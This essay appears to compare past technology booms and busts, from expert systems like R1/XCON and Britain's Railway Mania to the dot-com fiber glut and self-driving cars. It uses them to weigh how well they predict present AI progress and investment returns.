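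Haigh thinks there was no AI winter in 1974–1980, the dates that Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives for the first one. He found that SIGART, the main American society for people interested in AI, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Its parent organization grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. An observer who judged the field by its size would therefore have seen a boom during years that most histories describe as a decline. But membership measures interest rather than funding, and Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered.

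One approach, neural networks, did nearly disappear. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not compute certain functions, and funding soon dwindled to almost nothing. A 1983 textbook dismissed the subject in two sentences, saying that no such learning program had met with any success. Researchers went on developing neural networks under other names, and from 2012 the networks transformed the field. The textbook had described the results so far accurately, but those results were a poor guide to what the method could eventually do.

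### How an expert system works

By the mid-1970s many researchers had set aside general problem solving. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University argued that it was more useful to capture specialized knowledge, such as what a doctor knows about infections. An expert system stores such knowledge as a list of rules. A separate program, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of a case and applies those that fit.

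Suppose a company wants to check orders for computers, and its system has two rules:

1. If an order includes a disk drive but no controller to run it, then add a controller.
2. If an order includes a controller without a slot, and a cabinet has a free slot, then put the controller in that slot.

A customer orders a drive and forgets the controller. At first only rule 1 fits the facts, so the engine applies it and adds a controller to the order. The new fact makes rule 2 fit, so the engine assigns the controller a slot. Neither rule then fits, so the engine stops. This is called forward chaining, because the engine works from the facts toward a result. A system for diagnosis can work backward instead. It starts from a possible disease, finds the rules that would establish it and prompts the user for any missing facts.

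The engine contains no information about disk drives, so it also works with other rules. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from Mycin, its system for diagnosing blood infections, and offered the remaining "shell" for other fields. To fill a shell, a specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed experts, wrote rules, ran test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

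### R1 and its savings

The best-known expert system checked orders for computers. Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) often ordered incompatible parts or left out essential ones. DEC's staff corrected the orders by hand, and many attempts to automate the job had failed, according to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by the DEC researcher Polit. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built R1, which DEC called XCON.

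*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program for configuring computer orders, with 772 rules and a database of 420 parts. A typical computer had about 90 parts. In late 1979, six experts reviewed R1's work on 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After its developers corrected the rules, R1 configured all 50 orders properly. This is weak evidence of how it would handle new orders, since the developers had used the same 50 to correct the rules. DEC then put the program to work, which was a much harder test. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy.

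Estimates of R1's savings vary. The textbook that Muehlhauser quotes gives $40 million a year by 1986. Haigh reports that DEC boasted of saving $40 million with R1 and a related system combined. Middlesex University gives $25 million. Any of these figures would make R1 a commercial success.

R1 was also far from typical. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use. Some programs were trivial. A former industry analyst recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the standard demonstration from Teknowledge, a leading vendor, was a wine-choosing program of about 40 rules.

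### Why rule bases became expensive

DEC introduced new products constantly, and somebody had to write each change into R1. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. R1 had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, and 2,500 a few years later. Wright (1993) cites estimates of as many as 6,000 rules. He also cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge in R1 changed every year. If R1 had 6,000 rules and they changed at the same rate, DEC's staff had to revise roughly 50 a week.

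The rules also affected one another. In the 1980 version, an average of three other rules could apply immediately after any given rule, so anyone who changed one had to consider what might follow. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Firms that bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire AI specialists to maintain them, and few could afford as many as DEC, especially when a shortage had driven up wages.

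Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of their subject. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that common systems focused on a single task and often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge. A system with rules only for blood infections might therefore suggest an infection for a patient who had been poisoned. A doctor would notice that something else was wrong, but a program would need a rule to do so, and nobody can write rules for every possible surprise.

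Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up a group of early commercial systems and found that most had fallen out of use between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Failure to meet technical or financial targets did not explain most of the abandonments. Users had not accepted the systems, developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, so a company could abandon a system that worked well. Some of these problems still came from the technology, since a program that needs constant revision by hand is vulnerable when its developers leave.

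Sales figures show a similar pattern. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) compared a trade newsletter's forecasts for 1989 with the newsletter's own estimates of vendors' U.S. sales.

| Tools for building expert systems | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal computers and workstations, mid-priced | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
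| For mainframes | 175 | 400 | 237 |

Sales grew by 29% and 35%, which would be healthy in most industries, but fell 36% and 41% short of the forecasts. The newsletter's editor called these numbers rough and said the market was in its best shape in three years. He counted several hundred substantial systems in use and several thousand smaller ones, and expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better. Investors had expected far more. Gill mentions a predicted $4 billion market that turned out to be about a tenth that size.

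Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality people disputed, and startups with close ties to universities sold both in the same years. Oracle was one of the database startups. Relational databases became standard in large companies, while expert systems survived mainly inside other products. Senator (2026) notes in *Implications for AI Research* that Oracle and other database makers later built rule processing into their software.

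### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Lisp machines

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless they spent heavily on expert systems. The campaign succeeded. American companies formed a research consortium, DARPA began its Strategic Computing program in 1983, and Britain restored much of the support it had cut after Lighthill's report. Because governments were responding partly to one another, their spending was poor evidence of how well the technology worked.

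Japan spent roughly $400 million on its Fifth Generation computer project. Its engineers built experimental computers that carried out many logical inferences at once, but not the conversational machines in the original plan. Wikipedia lists the end of the project's original goals among AI's setbacks in the 1990s. DARPA made good progress on speech recognition, but at the end of 1987 it abandoned its showpiece self-driving vehicle.

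Some researchers had seen this coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel that Drew McDermott of Yale University opened by describing a "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field. In his worst case, self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, startups would collapse and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term AI. He said some people called this an "AI winter", and much of it happened within a few years. This unease makes the 1980s an awkward parallel for the present, when some leaders of AI laboratories are themselves predicting AGI within a few years.

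The hardware companies fell fastest. Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, and firms such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. Senator explains that Sun and Apollo, which made general-purpose workstations, had far more customers and soon overtook the specialists. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. The collapse could ruin investors in those machines without making expert systems work any worse, since customers could run much of the same software on cheaper computers. Cutter Information Corp. reported that ordinary hardware makers were earning significant sales from expert systems in 1989.

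### Two different cases, and only two

After the early 1970s, few researchers discussed human-level AI as something they might soon build. Muehlhauser looked for such forecasts in the boom of the 1980s and found very few, all based on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems. Even a breathless 1982 article in *Fortune* explained how hard it was to get simple programs to work. Vendors mainly promised a tool that would do one job and save money. Japan's plan was more ambitious, as was Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt in the United States to write down common sense as a vast set of facts and rules.

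In the first boom, researchers predicted human-level AI and were wrong about the date, so it belongs in a reference class with other such predictions, including later surveys of experts. In the second, vendors overestimated the market for a working product, and a forecaster could reasonably use it to think about sales of AI software. Counting both as failed predictions of human-level AI would double the apparent evidence, even though hardly anyone made that prediction during the second boom.

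The shared name makes this mistake easy. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, Brooks repeats a comparison from a book Narayanan co-wrote, which likens talking about "AI" in general to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, trucks and nuclear submarines. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) likewise treat AI as a changing collection of techniques, each with its own rises and falls.

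Two cases would be a tiny sample even if they were alike. *Broken Promises* (2018), an essay on the American booms, observes that busts have always followed them, but this has happened only twice. Laplace's rule, which Davidson started with, shows how little two cases can establish. In its general form, after s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If a success is a boom that does not end in a bust, two busts in two booms give the next boom a 1 in 4 chance of avoiding one. If Haigh is right that the 1970s had no winter, the record is one success in two, and the chance doubles to 1 in 2.

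A forecaster could add smaller episodes to the sample, such as the end of translation funding in 1966 and the retreat from neural networks around 1970. But these involved many of the same laboratories and funders, so they are not independent trials. All of these episodes are mostly records of funding and interest, and none shows how likely a particular AI method is to stop improving.

### What carries over to present AI

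The early researchers' most useful lesson is that a demonstration is good evidence only of the ability it demonstrates. SHRDLU's dialogue, for example, was poor evidence that the program could hold a different one. The 1982 *Fortune* article used the term "first-step fallacy" for the wider error of seeing a simple program succeed and assuming that more work of the same kind will produce a useful thinking machine. The same caution applies to a company's video of its new robot or AI model today, because the company chose what to show. R1's record was more convincing because DEC's customers chose the orders, but 80,000 computer orders were still no evidence of whether the program could do an unrelated task, such as planning a holiday.

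The way these systems improved does not carry over to large language models. R1 gained ability only when a person wrote or corrected a rule. In the 1979 test, it needed an average of 2.5 minutes of computer time per order. A machine ten times as fast would have cut that to 15 seconds, but R1 would have made the same mistakes. Lenat hoped that after about 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, but Haigh reports that the grand vision did not materialize. Large language models, by contrast, learn from huge amounts of text, and their developers have repeatedly improved them by adding computing power and data.

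People also made claims about computing power in the earlier booms. Minsky's remark about the IBM 704 was one, and Strategic Computing rested on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. But the earlier booms had no record of AI programs getting steadily better across many kinds of task as computers grew faster. Chess came closest, since faster search helped carry programs to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, but Deep Blue could only play chess. To judge whether present AI is different, forecasters should therefore check how many unrelated tasks improve together when developers add computing power and data.

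## Railways and the dot-com boom

Unlike early AI programs, which fell short of their developers' predictions, steam railways and the internet did most of what their promoters said they would. People took them up in huge numbers, yet many investors lost heavily. In 1855 the *Economist* praised Britain's railways as engineering but added that "commercially, they are great failures". Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who had earlier measured internet traffic at AT&T, quotes this verdict in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a long study of the boom that led to those failures. He thinks investors made much the same mistake in the railway and dot-com booms.

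### Britain's Railway Mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in the early 1840s, and many people thought it would need more than ten times as much. Parliament had to approve each line, because the companies needed legal power to make landowners sell. It approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846, but only eight in 1850.

Spending on railway construction in Britain peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) puts the total from 1844 through 1853 at about £180 million. Britain's annual gross domestic product (GDP) was then between £460 million and £600 million, so over the decade the railways absorbed roughly a third of one year's output. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* reports that investment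 rose from 5% of British GDP in 1844 to 13% in 1847, then halved, and that unemployment doubled. Almost all the money for the railways came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

Many of them bought shares by paying a small deposit. In "The Glenmutchkin Railway", an 1845 satire whose terms Odlyzko considers typical, investors pay £1 up front for a £20 share, and the company can "call" for the other £19 as construction goes on. If investors come to think the fully paid share will be worth £21, a gain of only 5%, someone who has paid £1 can sell for £2 and double their money. If they come to think it will be worth £19, the deposit is lost. *Democratising Speculation* (2020), a chapter in a history of financial bubbles, counts these partly paid shares among the causes of the boom, along with very low interest rates.

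Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, two years before spending did. The calls also help to explain this delay. Shareholders went on paying calls on shares that were losing value, and companies with half-built lines chose to finish them for a small return rather than abandon them for nothing. Even in 1850, with investors in despair, spending was higher than in any year before 1845. Heavy construction was therefore an unreliable sign of confidence in the railways' profits.

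### How investors misjudged the revenue

The railway companies forecast demand by hiring "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods already moving by road and canal and estimated from the counts what a new line would earn. The method worked very well in the 1830s, during an earlier and smaller railway mania. The lines financed in that mania eventually paid investors more than safe government bonds did, and *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) presents the episode as a wildly speculative boom that made money.

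Someone taking the outside view in 1844, with the last railway boom as the reference class, would therefore have expected the next one to be profitable. Many investors did reason from the earlier boom's profits. Even Charles Mackay, whose *Extraordinary Popular Delusions* (1841) is still the best-known book on financial manias, fell for this one. In October 1845 he assured the readers of his Glasgow newspaper that railways, unlike the South Sea scheme of 1720, had a "broad and secure" foundation.

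The railway boom of the 1840s differed from that of the 1830s mainly in size. British railways took in £6 million in 1845, and Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly expecting about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Revenue had grown about tenfold after the 1830s boom, but from a tiny base. Another tenfold rise would have taken it above 10% of GDP, and to about as much as the whole country paid in taxes.

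Odlyzko compares the investors to people whose business plan depends on fitting at least 150,000 fans into a ballpark built for 50,000. Anyone could reject that plan without knowing whether the team is good. Almost nobody did the equivalent calculation for the railways, though it required only published figures and arithmetic.

The shortfall came from both construction costs and revenue. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that promoters promised new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost. The lines actually cost 50–100% more and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, or 2.5% to 5% of the cost, before paying for coal, staff and repairs. On the East Anglian Railway, an extreme case, the cost per mile was more than double the estimate, and revenue per mile in 1855 was still a third below the forecast.

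Investors had hoped for dividends of 10% when government debt paid about 3%. Dividends on ordinary railway shares averaged about 2.8% from 1849 to 1858, by one estimate. Many people blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko concludes that false accounts hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them.

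Demand for rail travel was growing quickly. *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’* (Campbell, 2010) reports that third-class traffic on the ten largest railways nearly tripled between 1843 and 1846. But the companies then added track faster than customers, and revenue per mile fell by 40% between 1845 and 1850. Enthusiasts were roughly right about how big the railways would become, but their forecasts were decades too early. They had expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain reached about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. They had also hoped for annual revenue of £60 million. Revenue was £109 million in 1905, though in a much larger economy.

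### How far railway shares fell

Estimates of the fall in share prices vary with the companies and dates that historians choose.

| Measure | High | Later low or end of series | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard index, by Gayer, Rostow and Schwartz | 167.9, summer 1845 | 60.5, end of 1849 | 64% |
| Campbell's index of established railways | 1,718, August 1845 | 727, end of 1850 | 58% |
| London and North Western, Darwin's main railway holding | Its peak | Late 1849 | About 55% |
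| York and North Midland, Charlotte Brontë's holding | £120 | £20, late 1849 | 83% |

Campbell's index covers only railways already running at the start of 1843, or companies that later absorbed them, and gives more weight to the larger ones. The standard index also relies on a few established lines. Neither directly measures the new projects, so both may understate how much a typical buyer in 1845 lost.

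Campbell disputes that this was a bubble in the economist's sense. For each of 417 weeks, he compared the railways' share prices with those of 20 large companies in other industries, such as banks, insurers and docks. After allowing for differences in dividends, later dividend growth and risk, he found no week in which railway shares were significantly more expensive than the others. On this account, prices fell because the railways' earnings fell. Between July 1847 and the end of 1850, dividends dropped from 7.2% to 2.9% of the capital that shareholders had paid in.

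The result depends heavily on the allowance for later growth, which uses dividends that nobody could have known in 1845. Without that allowance, railway shares were significantly more expensive for between 31 and 110 weeks, depending on the formula. Campbell also studied established lines, while Odlyzko's argument is about what all the planned lines would have to earn together. Buyers may well have priced the old companies sensibly against their dividends, but that would not mean the economy could supply £60 million of railway revenue.

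### The American crash of 1873

American railways depended much more on debt. Ahamed (2026) writes in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that the US network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction, which peaked at nearly 5% of GDP. Many lines duplicated one another or crossed thinly populated states, and by the fall of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends.

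The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the west coast. By early 1873 he had raised only $14 million, partly because war between France and Prussia had unsettled European investors. He then lent the railway money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw their money at any time. On September 18, 1873, the largest New York banks refused to lend him more, and his bank closed. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

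In Britain, Parliament had limited how much railways could borrow, so few of them went bankrupt even when shareholders lost most of their money. An American railway with the same disappointing revenue could default on its bonds and frighten lenders away from other railways. To forecast how far losses will spread, one needs to know how companies raised their money as well as how much they spent. The American crash set railway building back by about five years, according to Ahamed, and two more booms and busts followed before the end of the century.

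### Online shops and fiber networks

The dot-com crash was two busts with different causes. Online retailers had no reliable way to profit from what they sold. Telecom companies sold a service people clearly wanted, but built far more capacity than anyone would soon use.

Goldfarb and Kirsch trace the retailers' strategy to a story that investors and founders shared, "get big fast". A shop would sell at a loss to attract customers, its costs would fall as it grew, and profits would follow. In February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys “R” Us, which had earned a profit of $376 million the year before. An index of 400 dot-com companies rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months. The broader Nasdaq took two and a half years to fall almost as far.

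As in the 1840s, many buyers were new to the market and paid only part of the price up front. Customers of E\*Trade, a cheap online broker for small investors, were over seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of the full-service broker Merrill Lynch.

The telecom companies were laying fiber-optic cable between cities. New long-distance networks in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion, and Odlyzko ranks them as one of the two biggest real investment disasters of the period. The other was in Europe, where phone companies spent a similar amount at auctions of radio frequencies for mobile internet. Companies actually spent this money, whereas shareholders lose only on paper when a share price falls.

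### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The fiber builders relied on the false claim, repeated by Reed Hundt, that Internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, though many people gave the figure as 100 days. In *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, a message to a mailing list of network operators, Odlyzko links the claim to Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore of the telecom company WorldCom and its network business, UUNET.

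CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, allows that traffic might have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996, but estimates that it doubled every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade. Promoters had applied the growth rate of those few months to the years that followed. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that even the yearly doubling he measured was unprecedented.

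The claim that internet traffic doubled about every hundred days was hard to check. Public measurement had lapsed in 1995, when the government-funded network that had carried much of the early internet's traffic shut down, and the companies that took over kept their figures private. Some people repeated the claim even when they had better data. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another, said that its traffic doubled every hundred days or so, but the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

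Simple arithmetic should have been enough to cast doubt on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days. At that rate, traffic doubles about 24 times in six years, which multiplies it by roughly 16 million. CAIDA calculated that producing that much traffic would require 500 million people to each use 1.5 megabits per second around the clock. Most users at the time had slow modems, spent about an hour a day online and used an average of about 5 kilobits per second while connected. Averaged over the whole day, that is about one seven-thousandth of what the claim required per person.

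The error was enormous for a company deciding how much cable to lay. Traffic grows about 158-fold in two years if it doubles every 100 days, but only fourfold if it doubles every year. A network built for the faster rate would have about 40 times the capacity needed at the slower rate, and several companies were building at once.

Rapid improvements in optical gear meant that a given amount of traffic needed fewer fibers. This worsened the fiber surplus and hurt the people who had paid for the cable.

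Internet traffic kept growing after the crash. In 2003 Odlyzko found that it had come close to doubling every year since 1997 and was still growing at nearly that rate. At that pace, traffic would have increased about fivefold during the two and a half years that the Nasdaq fell. Online sales also kept growing as a share of retail sales. The unused fiber still worked after its owner went bankrupt, and a new owner who bought it cheaply could make money at prices that would have ruined the company that laid it.

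### Scoring the forecasts of 1998–2000

Some well-known forecasts from those years were too pessimistic. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would be no greater than the fax machine's. Many people also doubted that online advertising would ever bring in much money. Sergey Brin and Larry Page argued in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users and that the world needed one run by academics, but Google, the company they founded, went on to make huge profits from search advertising.

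| Forecast | Outcome it concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster connections will make streaming, online shopping and cloud storage practical | Capability | Right |
| Traffic will keep doubling every 90 to 100 days | Adoption | Far too high |
| Traditional shops will soon be a thing of the past | Adoption | Wrong; they still made most US retail sales in 2026 |
| The internet will matter no more to the economy than the fax machine | Adoption and its economic effects | Far too low |
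| Online shops that grow fast enough will become profitable | Investment return | Wrong for eToys and many others |
| Online advertising will bring in little money | Investment return | Wrong |

The optimists did best on capability and worst on returns. Their record on adoption depends largely on whether they gave a date.

By September 2002 the Nasdaq was down 77% because companies had sold goods at a loss and laid too much cable. Neither mistake made the network less able to carry data, so a forecaster who concluded from the fall that the internet itself had been oversold would have been wrong. Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine would still have seemed astute at the time. In *Technology Bubbles*, Krugman (2025) now describes Britain's railway enthusiasts as right about the technology's potential, even though the financial returns fell short of the hype.

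### Returns, financing and AI

People cite the railways and the internet because both technologies worked, so the two cases cannot show how often promising technologies succeed. They are more useful for judging investment plans. Odlyzko tested the railway plans by adding up the revenue that all the planned lines would need and comparing it with what the country could plausibly pay. A forecaster can do the same for AI companies and their data centers without first predicting how good the models will become.

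The American crash is most relevant to how companies pay for AI. Ahamed worries that technology companies, which at first built data centers largely out of their own profits, now increasingly borrow, leaving them more exposed if revenue disappoints or lenders pull back. The analogy is sound here because a missed bond payment has much the same consequences whether the money went into track or computer chips.

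AI investors could lose money because progress was too fast, so their losses would not show that it had stalled. Canal owners lost money because transport improved. EconoFact points out that railways made many canals redundant, and suggests that a newer technology could do the same to today's large language models.

A financial crash could still slow AI down. After 1873, American companies stopped laying new track, but the existing trains could keep running. AI developers improve their models partly by spending more on computing power, so a sudden loss of funding might slow the improvement itself. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much recent progress came from extra spending and how much from better methods. Estimating that requires evidence from AI research rather than share prices from 1849 and 2002.

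## Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest recent parallel to present AI because they run on AI themselves. In the 2010s, several companies promised driverless cars within a few years and missed nearly all their deadlines. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, so those forecasts need to be reassessed, though people still cite the missed deadlines as a reason to expect less of chatbots.

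The score depends on what counts as self-driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, explains the usual scale in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the car helps with the driving but a person must always watch the road. At Level 4, the car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within one part of a city. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, but none exists yet. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries passengers for hire.

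### What companies promised

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015: a fully autonomous Tesla, with regulators' approval to follow by 2021 | 2018 | Neither happened on time |
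| Ford, August 2016: a ride service using cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | Ford never launched one |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| Musk, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip that year |
| General Motors, November 2017: a robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
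| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |

Brin's forecast could be considered correct if interpreted generously, because in 2017 Waymo began offering rides to selected Phoenix residents, with an employee at the wheel in case something went wrong. The other forecasts are harder to defend because they were about a specific product or quantity.

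Some people inside the industry were more cautious. Lashinsky (2019) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, admitted that self-driving cars would never be able to drive in all weather without some human input. His forecast was about Level 5 and was compatible with a large taxi business in sunny cities.

Investors paid heavily for the delays. In October 2022 *Bloomberg Businessweek* estimated that the industry had spent about $100 billion. The same month Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, a joint venture that investors had valued at more than $7 billion two years earlier, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, lasted longer. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits,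 and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Both exits were financial decisions. Ford's managers thought a profitable service was too far off to keep funding. That was a sensible reason to leave, but only weak evidence about what the cars could eventually do. Waymo, whose parent company could afford to wait, opened in San Francisco the same year Argo AI closed.

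### Why a good demonstration was far from a product

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone on public streets in Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public anywhere for another five years, and according to IIHS it began limited operation in Austin only in 2024. Someone watching Mahan's ride could easily have concluded that the problem was already solved.

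A single ride mostly tests ordinary driving. The difficulty lies in situations that are each rare but together common, such as a ladder in the road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a flooded underpass. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of awkward situation and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. It will then meet one every 10,000 miles, or roughly once a year for a typical American driver. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own. At these invented rates, they would have met about 130 awkward situations, and nearly 880 of the 1,000 kinds would not have come up at all.

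Average performance can hide this weakness. Suppose a robotaxi crashes once in 5 million ordinary miles but once in 1,000 awkward ones. If one mile in 10,000 is awkward, its overall rate is 0.3 crashes per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate in several American cities as 4.06 per million, so this hypothetical car looks more than 13 times as safe as a person. In a city where one mile in 100 is awkward, the same software would crash about 10 times per million miles, or two and a half times that human average. A company that has proved its cars in one city therefore still has to check them in the next.

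The undated essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* attributes the bad forecasts partly to AI researchers' previous experience. Deep learning, the method behind most present AI, is a form of machine learning, which had mostly been used for tasks such as choosing advertisements and recommending products online. A bad recommendation does almost no harm, so researchers grew used to calling a problem solved once a program scored well on a standard test. Engineers in other fields expect that, as the essay puts it, "The last 10% is 90% of the effort." They allow five or ten years to turn a successful prototype into a mass-market product, because the real world keeps producing cases they did not plan for.

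Waymo's history fits that rule. It opened its first public service five years after Mahan's ride and was serving more than a dozen cities about eleven years after it. The essay's complaint that the world was "still waiting" for self-driving cars is less accurate now, but its explanation for the wait still holds.

### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Rare failures are also hard to measure. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher.

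Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − F)^n

For the average human-driven vehicle, F is 0.0000000109. To find the distance that such a vehicle would cover without a death only 5% of the time, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet with the human death rate would have only a one in 20 chance of driving about 275 million miles without killing anyone. If a self-driving fleet does so, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 1.3 million miles were less than half of one percent of it.

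That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes no deaths. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Proving that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer if the difference is modest. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than people would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take those hundred cars about 500 years. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone, and would also need simulations, pilot projects and other evidence.

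*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, rely on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for a car that is 20% safer, because a fleet would see dozens of deaths over such distances, but it matters a great deal for a much safer car. For one that is 80% safer, RAND's formula gives only 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. Counting the possible numbers of deaths exactly gives about 580 million, which a large commercial fleet can drive in a few years.

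Another objection is that the calculation leaves out the many precautions that anyone building such a car would take, as a researcher points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list. Those precautions already give some confidence in the car, so it is more realistic to ask how much the test miles add to that confidence. RAND's approach starts from no knowledge of the car except its mileage, much as Davidson's semi-informative prior starts from no knowledge of AI except how long people have worked on it. In both cases, evidence about how the system works can justify a stronger conclusion than the miles or years alone. The researcher still finds the simple calculation useful, because people keep claiming great safety on far too little evidence.

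Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they are easier to study. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to pass the simplest test of whether self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Companies can therefore now say a good deal about how often their cars injure people, but much less about deaths.

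### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's published safety data. Waymo had reported 220.6 million three months earlier, so its cars drove about 51 million miles that quarter, almost 40 times as far as Google's test cars drove from 2009 to 2015.

Waymo's robotaxi service has also spread quickly. It was in 14 cities in early September, after it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California requires companies to report their rides, and Waymo's total there for September was 1,528,823, or about 357,000 a week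 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Two sets of figures compare Waymo's crashes with those of people driving in the same places. Waymo's own figures cover all its driverless miles on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas. The independent IIHS study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
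|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury (Waymo's figures) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle (Waymo's figures) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's figures) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Serious enough that a person would normally report it to the police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

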